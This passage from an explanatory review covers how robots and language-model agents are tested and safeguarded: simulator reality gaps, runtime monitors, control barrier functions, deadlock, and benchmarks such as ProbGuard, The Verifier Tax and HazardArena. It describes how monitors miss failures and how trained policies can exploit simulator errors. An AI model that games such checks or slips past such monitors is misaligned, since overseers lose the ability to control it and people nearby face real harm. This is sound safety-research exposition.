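The simplest remedy is to stop tuning, write down a prediction and then run new trials. The handover simulator could predict the success rate for ten new volunteers, or for a heavier leg. If it predicted 88% and the new volunteers succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, it would clearly be wrong about something. If they succeeded in 87, that would be real evidence for the simulator, because the researchers couldn't have tuned it to fit those trials.

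New trials can also correct a simulator that is wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few pairs, each consisting of a real trial and a simulation of the same situation. In its basic form, the estimate is

average success in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs,

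where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated handovers. The tester then runs both the simulation and the real robot in 50 more situations, chosen at random. The simulated robot succeeds 40 times and the real one 44 times, a difference of 8 percentage points. Adding this difference to the original 80% gives a corrected estimate of 88% for the real robot. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid no matter how poor the simulator is, as long as the situations are a random sample of those the tester cares about.

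A poor simulator makes this interval wide, however. If the simulated and real robots succeed and fail in the same situations, most of the differences are zero and a few pairs are enough for a narrow interval. But a simulator can have the right average and still be wrong about individual situations. If the real and simulated robots each succeed 88% of the time, but independently, they will disagree in about 21% of pairs. The corrected estimate is then about 1.4 times as uncertain as one based on the real trials alone. Webster and colleagues compared only averages, so their results don't show how well the simulator matches individual handovers.

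In tests with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues used simulations to reduce the number of real trials needed for a similar level of certainty by 20–25%. That reduction is useful but modest, and in one case the simulations differed so much from reality that they didn't help at all.

### Where the reality gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses "reality gap" for differences between the simulated and real surroundings, and "performance gap" for differences in how well the robot performs in them. After tuning, the handover simulator had a performance gap of only 0.2 percentage points, although its simulated person was just a head and a hand. A small performance gap on one task therefore doesn't mean that the simulator is realistic, or that it will work for another task.

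Contact between objects is a major source of error in simulation. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip or separate. To save time, simulators often treat contact as a few points with simple friction, which can make a grasp unstable for no physical reason. Even a good friction model needs the right parameter values, and the handover simulator initially used defaults.

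Other differences develop over time. Joints loosen as they wear. A battery's voltage drops when the motors work hard, so the real robot may have less force available than the simulated one. A simulator that matches a new robot may no longer match it a year later.

Aljalbout and colleagues add that a robot trained in simulation can learn to exploit such errors. For example, it might rely on a grip that works only because the simulator simplifies friction. Testing the robot in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the test would contain the same error.

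### False alarms and missed failures

A simulator can show failures that don't happen on the real robot, or miss failures that do. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) measured both kinds of error with a small wheeled robot that steers along a track using a camera and a neural network. They searched for patches of noise that would make the robot leave the track when added to the camera image. They then tried 60 of these patches on the physical robot and compared each result with two simulated runs.

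| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot left the track, the real one did too 95% of the time (58 of 61). The simulation gave few false alarms, so an engineer could reasonably start fixing a failure before reproducing it on the real robot. But only 67% of the real failures (58 of 86) also occurred in simulation. When the simulated robot stayed on the track, the real one left it 47% of the time (28 of 59), so a pass in simulation was very weak evidence that the real robot would pass.

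These percentages don't apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers had searched for noise that would cause trouble. The simulated track was also a large oval with long straights, while the real one was a U-shaped loop with tighter turns, which leave a robot less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues suggest that sensor noise, friction or lighting may explain the missed failures, but the tighter track could also explain many of them. A comparison on identical tracks would help to separate these causes. The 120 comparisons count each of the 60 real results twice, so they are weaker evidence than 120 independent comparisons would be.

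The same imbalance may explain why some engineers worry little about the reality gap. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers who reviewed simulated failures of industrial robots found them realistic and similar to ones they had seen on real robots. Half had no concern about the gap and half had only marginal concern. Their judgement is good evidence that simulated failures often match real ones, but they couldn't tell from those failures how many others the simulator had missed. One engineer still recommended retesting on real robots, and some pointed out that industrial obstacles are rarely as uniform as simulated boxes and cylinders.

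Simulations can also help to explain failures. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared a robot arm with its simulated copy, using separately trained controllers. With familiar objects, the most common failure in both was putting the object in the wrong place (69% of real failures and 62% of simulated ones).

### When the "real" system is another simulation

Trinh and colleagues also compared their formal model of five robots with the robots' ROS2 program. In the three set-ups that the model checker found safe, all 15 runs of the program finished without a collision. In the three unsafe set-ups, 10 of 15 runs failed. They conclude that the model accurately predicts how the system behaves.

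But that system was also a simulation. The same researchers wrote the model and the program, and used the same rules for planning routes and avoiding obstacles in each. The program also generated its own laser readings, so no real sensor could introduce errors. When the two behaved differently in early tests, the researchers revised the model, for example by making its grid finer. As with the handover, some of the agreement comes from this adjustment.

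The comparison can still show whether the formal model has left out something important in the program, such as a change to how the robots take corners. Five runs per set-up are few even for this, since a collision that happens in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

The model also produced a design rule that could be tested on real robots. The researchers require each move to take at least twice the time between scans for obstacles. The robots scan every 100 milliseconds, so they must take at least 0.2 seconds to cross a cell 25.5 cm wide, which limits their speed to about 1.28 m per second. With a scan every 140 milliseconds, the limit falls to 0.91 m per second. In one of the unsafe set-ups, a robot drove at 1 m per second with the slower scanner, and all five runs failed. A real scanner may sometimes deliver its readings late, which would make the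 safe speed lower than the formula suggests.

### When the hardware can't meet the requirements

Simulated hardware can also be stronger than real hardware. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) studied a robot arm for catching old rocket stages in orbit. The arm has to find a good place to grip the rocket's nozzle, close its gripper and pull the debris closer.

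The researchers first proved properties of the algorithm that chooses where to grip, for example that it picks the best-scoring grip it has found. To do this, they had to replace some of the software's library functions with simplified versions. They then simulated a 500 kg spacecraft catching a 9 kg target and repeated the task in a laboratory, with one robot arm acting as the spacecraft and another as the floating target.

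Two requirements held in simulation but not in the laboratory. The arm was supposed to pull the target between 0.3 and 0.5 m, but its safety mode enforced a shorter pull. The gripper was supposed to apply 180 newtons, its maximum, but didn't always do so. The proof about choosing a grip couldn't have revealed either problem, since it didn't cover the gripper's strength or the arm's reach.

In response, the researchers changed the requirements to a pull of 0.2–0.5 m and a force of 100–180 newtons. This can be the right decision if the original numbers were stricter than the task needs. They based the new force range on experiments, and in a separate test the target slipped out of the gripper at 40 newtons. But loosening a requirement until the robot passes solves only the verification problem. Validation still requires showing that 100 newtons will hold a real rocket stage.

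The laboratory can't fully settle this, because it is also only a model of the real task. The target was a 3D-printed nozzle, and a robot arm imitated its weightless motion. Every test, whether in simulation or in the laboratory, started with the target motionless relative to the spacecraft, so none showed what would happen if the debris were still tumbling. The limits on force and distance came from the laboratory equipment. If a spacecraft carried a stronger gripper or an arm with a longer reach, engineers would have to repeat the tests with that hardware.

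## Can safeguards during operation make up for what testing misses?

A robot will eventually meet a situation that none of its pre-release tests included. Engineers therefore often add a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the system in operation and warns or intervenes when it breaks a rule or is about to. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) points out that a monitor gives precise information about what the robot is doing now but covers only the runs that actually happen. A model checker covers every possible run, but it examines a model of the robot instead of the robot itself.

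A monitor can be much simpler than the system it watches. A neural network that steers a warehouse robot may have millions of parameters, but checking whether the robot is about to hit a shelf takes only its position, its speed and a little arithmetic.

### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design called the Simplex architecture. A complex, unverified main controller proposes each action, and a monitor predicts where the action would lead. If the predicted state is safe, the robot carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise, a switch hands control to a backup controller. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, for example, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

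*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule in one line:

action taken = proposed action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; backup action, otherwise.

The safe set must include only states from which the backup can still prevent a crash. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and checks its situation ten times a second. It needs 1 m to stop. If the safe set included every state in which the robot isn't touching the wall, the monitor would let it drive on until it was about 20 cm away, too late to stop. With the correct set, if a check finds the robot 1.15 m from the wall, the monitor rejects another tenth of a second at full speed, because that would bring the robot to 0.95 m, too close to stop. The backup instead brakes the robot to a halt 15 cm from the wall.

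The guarantee holds at every step because the robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and the monitor allows only actions that lead to another such state. The backup can therefore always keep the robot safe, whatever the main controller does.

A safeguard can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a robot is required to have collisions on fewer than 1 trip in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this directly takes about 300,000 trips without a collision. But the robot also meets the requirement if its main controller gets into danger on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000 and the safeguard fails in fewer than 1 dangerous situation in 100. Testing these two claims takes only about 3,000 trips and 300 dangerous situations.

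The shortcut works only if the 300 test situations resemble those in which the main controller fails. If the controller and the monitor share a camera, low sun can blind both at once. Both tests could easily miss this kind of common-cause failure.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the monitor has correct information, the backup acts in time and the system has a safe state to go to. Separate sensors help with the first condition. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for inspecting nuclear plants whose safety system must be physically separate from the control system and independent of it.

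A monitor whose software has been proved correct still needs good sensors. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for human–robot work with machine-checked proofs of its behaviour, including that it prevents the robot from continuing when its rules class the situation as unsafe. Such proofs can't show that a camera has detected the person, and the developers haven't yet run the monitor on a physical robot. In the study of the robot arm for catching space debris, monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced on purpose, which is useful evidence but covers only faults that someone had thought of.

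A robot arm can usually stop safely, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a humanoid robot may fall over if it loses power. During the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, which is unsafe. Safeguards for self-driving cars mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which proposes also checking whether the car can still complete its journey.

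A human supervisor can take the monitor's place, but people tend to check less as a machine becomes more reliable.

### How much distance does a robot need to keep?

Around people, the usual safe state is a stationary robot, so the monitor has to know how much room the robot needs to stop. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, gives a formula for this *protective separation distance*, whatever its legal force. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out, the distance is

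S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person can move towards the robot before it has stopped. It equals the person's speed multiplied by the robot's reaction time plus its stopping time.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
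- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 m per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The worker walks towards it at 1.6 m per second, the standard assumption when the person's speed isn't measured, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

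| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach (S_h) | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 m |
| Robot's reaction (S_r) | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking (S_s) | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Margins (C + Z_d + Z_r) | assumed | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

If the worker runs at 3 m per second, S_h rises to 1.2 m and the total to 1.65 m, so a robot that starts to react at 1.09 m reacts too late. Even if the sensors are perfect, the worker reaches the arm after about 0.29 seconds, while the arm is still moving at almost 0.4 m per second. This happens even though the monitor applies its rule correctly, because the rule assumes a slower worker.

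Assuming that people move more slowly shortens the calculated separation distance, which can make a robot look much easier to fit into a small space. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used the standard speed of 1.6 m per second and calculated a distance of about 0.8 m for a small arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reports only about 0.35 m for another arm, partly because it assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m per second, given the size of the workspace. With the standard speed, the same calculation gives about 0.53 m. The slower speed may be reasonable for someone standing at a bench, but a quick reach could exceed it.

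The robot can slow down instead of stopping as soon as someone comes within the full distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the formula in reverse to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. In the example above, the arm at half speed would brake in half the time and need only about 0.69 m. As its speed approaches zero, the required distance falls to 0.36 m, made up of the margins and the 0.16 m that the worker can walk during the reaction time.

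A handover requires contact, so the robot cannot keep a minimum distance from the person throughout. As an alternative, the specification limits force. A moving robot may touch a person if the energy of the impact stays below a threshold, which engineers convert into a speed limit for each part of the body.

### The gantry robot and the operator

The simulated warehouse competition mentioned earlier shows that things can go wrong whether or not someone monitors the distance between the robot and people. In the 2020 competition, teams programmed a gantry robot to collect parts and were scored on choosing the right parts, placing them accurately and working fast. Ferrando, Kootbally and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification of the ARIAC competition* (2020) that a robot could hit a simulated person and still get the highest score.

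They added a monitor that received the speeds of the robot and the operator, and the distance between them, 100 times a second. It checked whether

distance ≥ 2.5 × operator's speed + 1.0 × robot's speed + 2.6 m.

If the operator walks at 1.6 m per second and the robot moves at 1 m per second, they must stay 7.6 m apart. This is about seven times the distance in the previous example, mainly because this robot takes a full second to react and another 1.5 seconds to stop. The researchers set the braking distance to zero, although a robot that brakes evenly from 1 m per second over 1.5 seconds travels 0.75 m. The 2.6 m margin can cover this, but that leaves less room for other errors.

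The monitor needed no access to a team's code, so it could check any controller. When a sample controller was about to drive the robot into the operator, the monitor detected the violation and logged an error but did not stop the robot. A monitor like this could therefore improve the scoring but not protect anyone.

By 2023, if the gantry robot came too close to the operator, the software disabled the robot for 15 seconds, instantly moved the operator to a safe place and penalised the team. Becker, Downs and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the Human Presence among Robots in the ARIAC 2023*, studied the two teams that submitted the assembly trials with an operator. Neither had programmed its robot to avoid the operator, although both could get the operator's position for free. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too mild to make avoidance worthwhile. The team that finished both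 trials had in effect relied on the software to keep the operator safe.

Becker and colleagues then ran that team's controller at all four assembly stations. At one station, the robot finished in 47 seconds alone but never finished with the operator present, because it spent most of the time disabled. This station was the operator's first stop and was close to where the software put the operator after each violation. When the researchers changed the first stop, the robot finished in 61 to 105 seconds, depending on how the operator behaved.

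They had programmed three kinds of operator, including a helpful one that turned round when it saw the robot and an antagonistic one that walked towards it. At one station, the helpful operator caused three violations, as many as the antagonistic one. Real factories also can't instantly move a worker out of the way, so a robot that stops whenever someone is near could stay stopped as long as that person is working nearby.

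### Control barrier functions

A robot that slows down early needs fewer emergency stops. Engineers can achieve this with a *control barrier function*, a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it isn't. The robot may take only actions that satisfy

(rate of change of h) + γh ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the robot can't leave the set.

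Suppose a robot approaches a stationary person and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.5 m. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m per second from 2.5 m away and up to 0.5 m per second from 1 m away. At 0.5 m, it may not move any closer.

The condition can serve as a filter on an unverified controller. At each moment, the filter sets the speed to the permitted value closest to the one the controller outputs. At 1 m, it leaves an output of 0.3 m per second unchanged and reduces 2 m per second to 0.5 m per second.

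The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. With γ = 2, the robot could approach at 2 m/s from 1.5 m away. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop, so it would hit the person. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) includes the stopping distance in h, so that a faster robot has to keep further away.

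### When every robot is safe but none can move

Suppose two robots with such filters drive straight at each other across an open floor, each heading for the other's starting point. Both slow down, stop at the minimum distance and stay there. They have room to drive around each other, but each main controller commands a velocity straight ahead, and the closest velocity the filter permits is zero.

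*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) describes deadlock as a balance of forces, in which the pull towards the goal cancels the push of the safety constraint. Deadlock occurs just as the robots are about to violate the safety rule, so it is a side effect of the safety filter working as intended. The same researchers found in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) that analysing deadlocks becomes roughly exponentially harder as the number of robots grows.

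Constraints can also contradict each other. Suppose a robot is in a narrow corridor with people walking towards it from both sides at 1 m per second. Each is 0.8 m away, the minimum distance is 0.5 m and γ = 1, so h is 0.3 m on both sides. The robot must move right at 0.7 m per second or faster to satisfy the constraint for the person on the left, and left at least that fast to satisfy the one for the person on the right, so no velocity satisfies both.

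Engineers can make the filter return an answer anyway by letting it violate a constraint at a high penalty, but this weakens the guarantee. Rostomyan and colleagues compensate with a larger safety margin. They also show that raising the penalty can't eliminate the violation entirely, because part of it comes from the robots' limited braking.

Several remedies for deadlock let each robot act on its own. In *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a robot checks for a coming deadlock at every step and changes its speed just enough to avoid any it finds. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) uses an indicator to decide when robots should start resolving a deadlock. Grover and colleagues developed an algorithm for robots that are already stuck and proved that it gets them to their goals without collisions.

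Rostomyan and colleagues instead use a central controller for robots whose straight corridors cross in a shared zone. The engineer sets a preference for which robot in each pair should yield, and that robot accelerates less even before the two come close. Either robot can still go first, unlike with a fixed order. The researchers prove that deadlock cannot occur if the preferences and the robots' ordinary controllers meet certain conditions. In simulations, the remaining robots continued to coordinate when one failed.

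This is a strong result for a warehouse with one operator, although the evidence beyond the proof comes from simulations. The definition of deadlock also covers only a complete standstill before any robot has got through. A central controller would not have helped the Waymo, Cybercab and Zoox that blocked a street in Austin, because the three cars belonged to different companies.

### Predicting what a language-model agent will do

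A monitor can use a formula to predict where a braking robot will stop, but not what a language-model agent will do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from earlier runs. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often each situation led to each of the others in 30 recorded runs of a task. The monitor uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will remain safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

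Suppose a household robot has left the kitchen with the stove on and must return within ten minutes. At each step, it has a 60% chance of returning, a 30% chance of staying away and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. The chance that it exceeds the limit before returning is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%, so the chance that it stays safe is about 86%. A monitor that intervenes when the chance of staying safe is below 90% would intervene here, but one with a threshold of 70% would not.

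Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. When it detected a risk, the monitor either stopped the agent or prompted it to reconsider.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Prompts the agent to reconsider (threshold 90%) | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent (threshold 90%) | 2.6% | 10.4% |
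| Stops the agent (threshold 30%) | 29.2% | 49.0% |

Prompting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, as Dantas and colleagues report in their survey. The agent completed 47.7% of tasks. (They give a completion rate of 80.4%, but this is the share of the original rate that remained.) Stopping the agent at the same threshold was safer but left about 90% of tasks unfinished. When it was stopped at the lowest threshold, the agent completed about as many tasks as with prompting, but with twice as much unsafe behaviour. An agent that can correct itself therefore seems much more useful than one that can only stop, at least in this simulation.

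The threshold also determines whether a warning comes in time. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried the same method in a driving simulator, on seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms in the safe scenarios they tested. But in three of the seven dangerous ones, it gave less than a second's warning, and in one of these only 0.01 seconds. With a threshold of 70%, it gave at least 13 seconds' warning in six of the seven, but raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

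### The cost of blocking single actions

Many safeguards for language-model agents check one action at a time. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with simulated customers. The agents had to follow rules such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. In the strictest design, a checker that knew these rules reviewed each action, and the agent had to revise any action the checker rejected. The agent and the checker ran on the same small open-weight model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B.

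The checker blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without breaking a rule. The table compares agents without a checker to agents in the strictest design.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
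| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In the table, safe completion was already close to zero without a checker, and the checker left it unchanged or raised it slightly. The result therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduces safe completion.

One reason is that a single violation makes a whole run unsafe. If an agent attempts ten forbidden actions and the checker has an independent 94% chance of blocking each, it blocks all ten only 54% of the time. This can't fully explain why 97% of GPT-OSS-20B's completed shop tasks involved a violation even with the checker. The separate program that audited the runs probably counted violations that the checker did not recognise.

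Sah and colleagues also report that agents failed to find a permitted way to continue after nearly 85% of interventions. But agents often failed tasks without any intervention too. In the designs with a checker, they completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the checker rejected an action but no other error occurred. The clearest drawback of these designs was the extra computation, since they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an agent without a checker.

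Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the survey's claim about safe completion as "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially. The claim rests on one study of one kind of task, with no confidence interval for the two main figures. More capable models might also recover better after a rejection.

The checker also had no equivalent of a backup controller, so if it rejected three attempts in a row, the system let the third through. This happened in only 28 runs and barely affected the results, but a real safeguard would need a safe action to take instead.

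Agent-C, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey rates the certainty of this kind of result as "Very Low" too. The 100% figure also covers only rules that have been written down.

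## How are robots run by large AI models tested?

Writing down every rule in advance is especially hard for robots that take instructions in everyday language, because people can ask them to do almost anything.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many of these robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model from Google DeepMind, which learned from a year of recordings of two-armed robots. It receives the instruction and the current camera images, outputs one second of movement as 50 successive commands, then repeats the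 process with new images. In some models, each command is seven numbers: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

Other robots use a language model as a planner. The model may break "tidy the kitchen" into steps that the robot already knows how to do. Or it may translate the instruction into a formal goal for a *classical planner*, a conventional search program that finds a sequence of actions leading to the goal. Engineers can check a formal goal, but they can't tell from seven numbers what the robot is trying to achieve.

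Engineers could list the requirements for BERT 2 because it had one task. Suppose a household robot can move 100 objects to 100 places. The instruction "put this there" then has 10,000 versions, and somebody would have to decide which are acceptable. A phone may go on a tray but not on a hot cooktop. Whether an action is safe can also depend on the scene. Closing a laptop is harmless unless scissors are lying on the keyboard. Showing that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts at each version would take about 30 million trials without a failure. People also phrase the same request in many ways. Choromanski and colleagues included spelling mistakes and Spanish in their tests, but covered only 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

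### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose someone tells a robot to warm some milk and then turn off the hob. A language model might translate this into temporal logic as

F warm(milk) ∧ F off(hob),

where F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is well formed and looks right. But the hob is off before the robot starts, so the second half is true from the beginning. The robot could turn on the hob, warm the milk and leave the hob on, and a verifier would correctly prove that this plan satisfies the formula. A better translation is

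F warm(milk) ∧ F G off(hob),

which requires that from some moment on, the hob stays off. The first version is missing a single letter. Even the second sets no limit on how hot the milk may get.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models preserve the meaning of a task description when they translate it into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. The tasks were simple, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms. A program turned each translation into a graph of objects and facts, and checked whether renaming the objects could make it match the correct graph. As mentioned earlier, about 96% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best result was 34.2%, from a version of Google's Gemma 2 that the researchers had trained for the task.

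Many of the errors were less serious than a burning hob. These versions of the tasks don't sort objects into types, but the models often did, probably because they had seen other versions in training.

Dantas and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that specification is the bottleneck in verifying language-model agents. For simple tasks, the figures are now badly out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested newer models in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), giving them about 60 problems from the same benchmark and up to two chances to correct each translation. GPT-5.5 preserved the meaning in 93% of cases, or 98% if it also saw a worked example. Opus 4.7 got all 60 right. By the rule of three, 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with an error rate of up to 5%. At a 5% error rate, a robot that receives 20 instructions a day would misunderstand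 an average of one a day.

Tasks that involve time or quantities are harder to assess. The automatic checks accepted 93–100% of the newer models' translations, but only 7–25% had the same structure as the reference version. A correct translation can have a different structure, so the true share of correct translations is somewhere between the two figures. The automatic checks can't determine it reliably. One of them uses a second language model to compare the translation with the original description, and when the researchers reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13.

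The benchmark descriptions are also tidier than most people's requests. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood used 90 informal goals written by employees of their company, many of whom had never used a planning language. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the objects and actions available, and the right response was to point this out. Six models from 2025 handled 92–96% of the goals correctly. In most of the errors, the model wrote a formal goal when none was possible. This is probably the worse kind of error for a robot, because it then carries out a task that nobody requested, while wrongly rejecting an instruction only wastes time.

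Language models may soon make the separate planner unnecessary. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 planning tasks by itself, while the best classical planner solved 234. But to verify any plan, engineers still need a formal goal to check it against.

### The same movement in a dangerous setting

A vision-language-action model has no formal goal to check, so researchers test what it does. *Semantic safety* is the ability to recognise that an ordinary action is dangerous in a particular setting. For example, a robot that puts a plug into a socket can use the same movement to put a fork into one.

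A robot's safety is difficult to test because a clumsy robot can look safe. If a robot is told to put a fork into a socket and fails to, it may have recognised the danger or it may have missed. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each dangerous task with safe ones that need nearly the same movement. A robot that can do the safe tasks but doesn't do the dangerous one is probably responding to the danger.

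They trained four models (OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0) on demonstrations of safe tasks only. In simulation, as the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers then ran π0 on a real robot arm, with 100 trials per condition and harmless substitutes such as a soft mannequin for the baby. They repeated the tests after adding an equal number of training demonstrations in which the robot backs away from a dangerous task. The table shows how often the robot completed each task.

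| Task | Safe version | Dangerous version | Safe version, after refusal training | Dangerous version, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
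| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Before refusal training, the danger made little difference to what the robot did, which is unsurprising because none of its demonstrations showed a robot refusing. The result shows that what a model has learned about knives and babies from text and images doesn't automatically affect how it moves a robot.

Refusal training improved the results a lot, but the refusals used in training came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the robot may do worse with hazards it hasn't seen. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions look alike, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. Even 0 failures in 100 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%.

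Counting only completed tasks can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues recorded whether the robot came within 10 cm of the relevant object, whether it reached a point where harm was imminent, and whether it completed the task. In the simulated outlet task, NORA completed the task slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% versus 36%) but reached the point of imminent harm much more often (62% versus 46%). A tester who looked only at completion would have considered NORA safer.

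As an alternative to refusal training, the researchers had a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, examine the scene and stop the robot if it detected a hazard. It detected every electrical and fire hazard but also raised a false alarm in a third of the safe fire scenarios. It detected none of the threats to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

### What the robot is allowed to do

A robot can also do something harmless that it had no permission to do, like opening a restricted door to deliver a parcel. Most tests would count the delivery as a success. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring seven properties that such tests miss. These include whether a robot uses only the abilities it is authorised to use, how quickly a person can override it, and whether its records show who requested an action and which rules applied.

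Two of the seven concern change, where existing tests are weakest. One measures whether a robot still follows its rules after a software update, and the other measures whether rules that worked in simulation or on one robot still work elsewhere. The researchers developed the benchmark from their own designs for robot software, so results from other teams' robots would be especially useful.

Robots that follow everyday language can also be susceptible to manipulated instructions, so tests with well-meaning users cover only part of the risk.

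### Testing a robot inside a generated video

Real trials need a robot, someone to reset the scene after each attempt and, for dangerous tasks, a lot of care. Conventional simulators need a 3D model of every object. Tests can avoid these requirements by using a *world model*, a neural network trained on video that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each movement.

The test starts with one real image. The robot's model receives this image and an instruction, and outputs a movement. The world model generates the images that should follow, the robot's model responds to those, and so on. A person or another AI model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

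Choromanski and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 into a simulator and used it to compare eight versions of their robot model on five tasks. Across the whole study, they checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

They also used an image editor to change the starting scenes, then recreated the changes with real objects. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would affect the robot's performance least and an unfamiliar object to pick up would affect it most. The videos showed why the robot failed. In one, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana.

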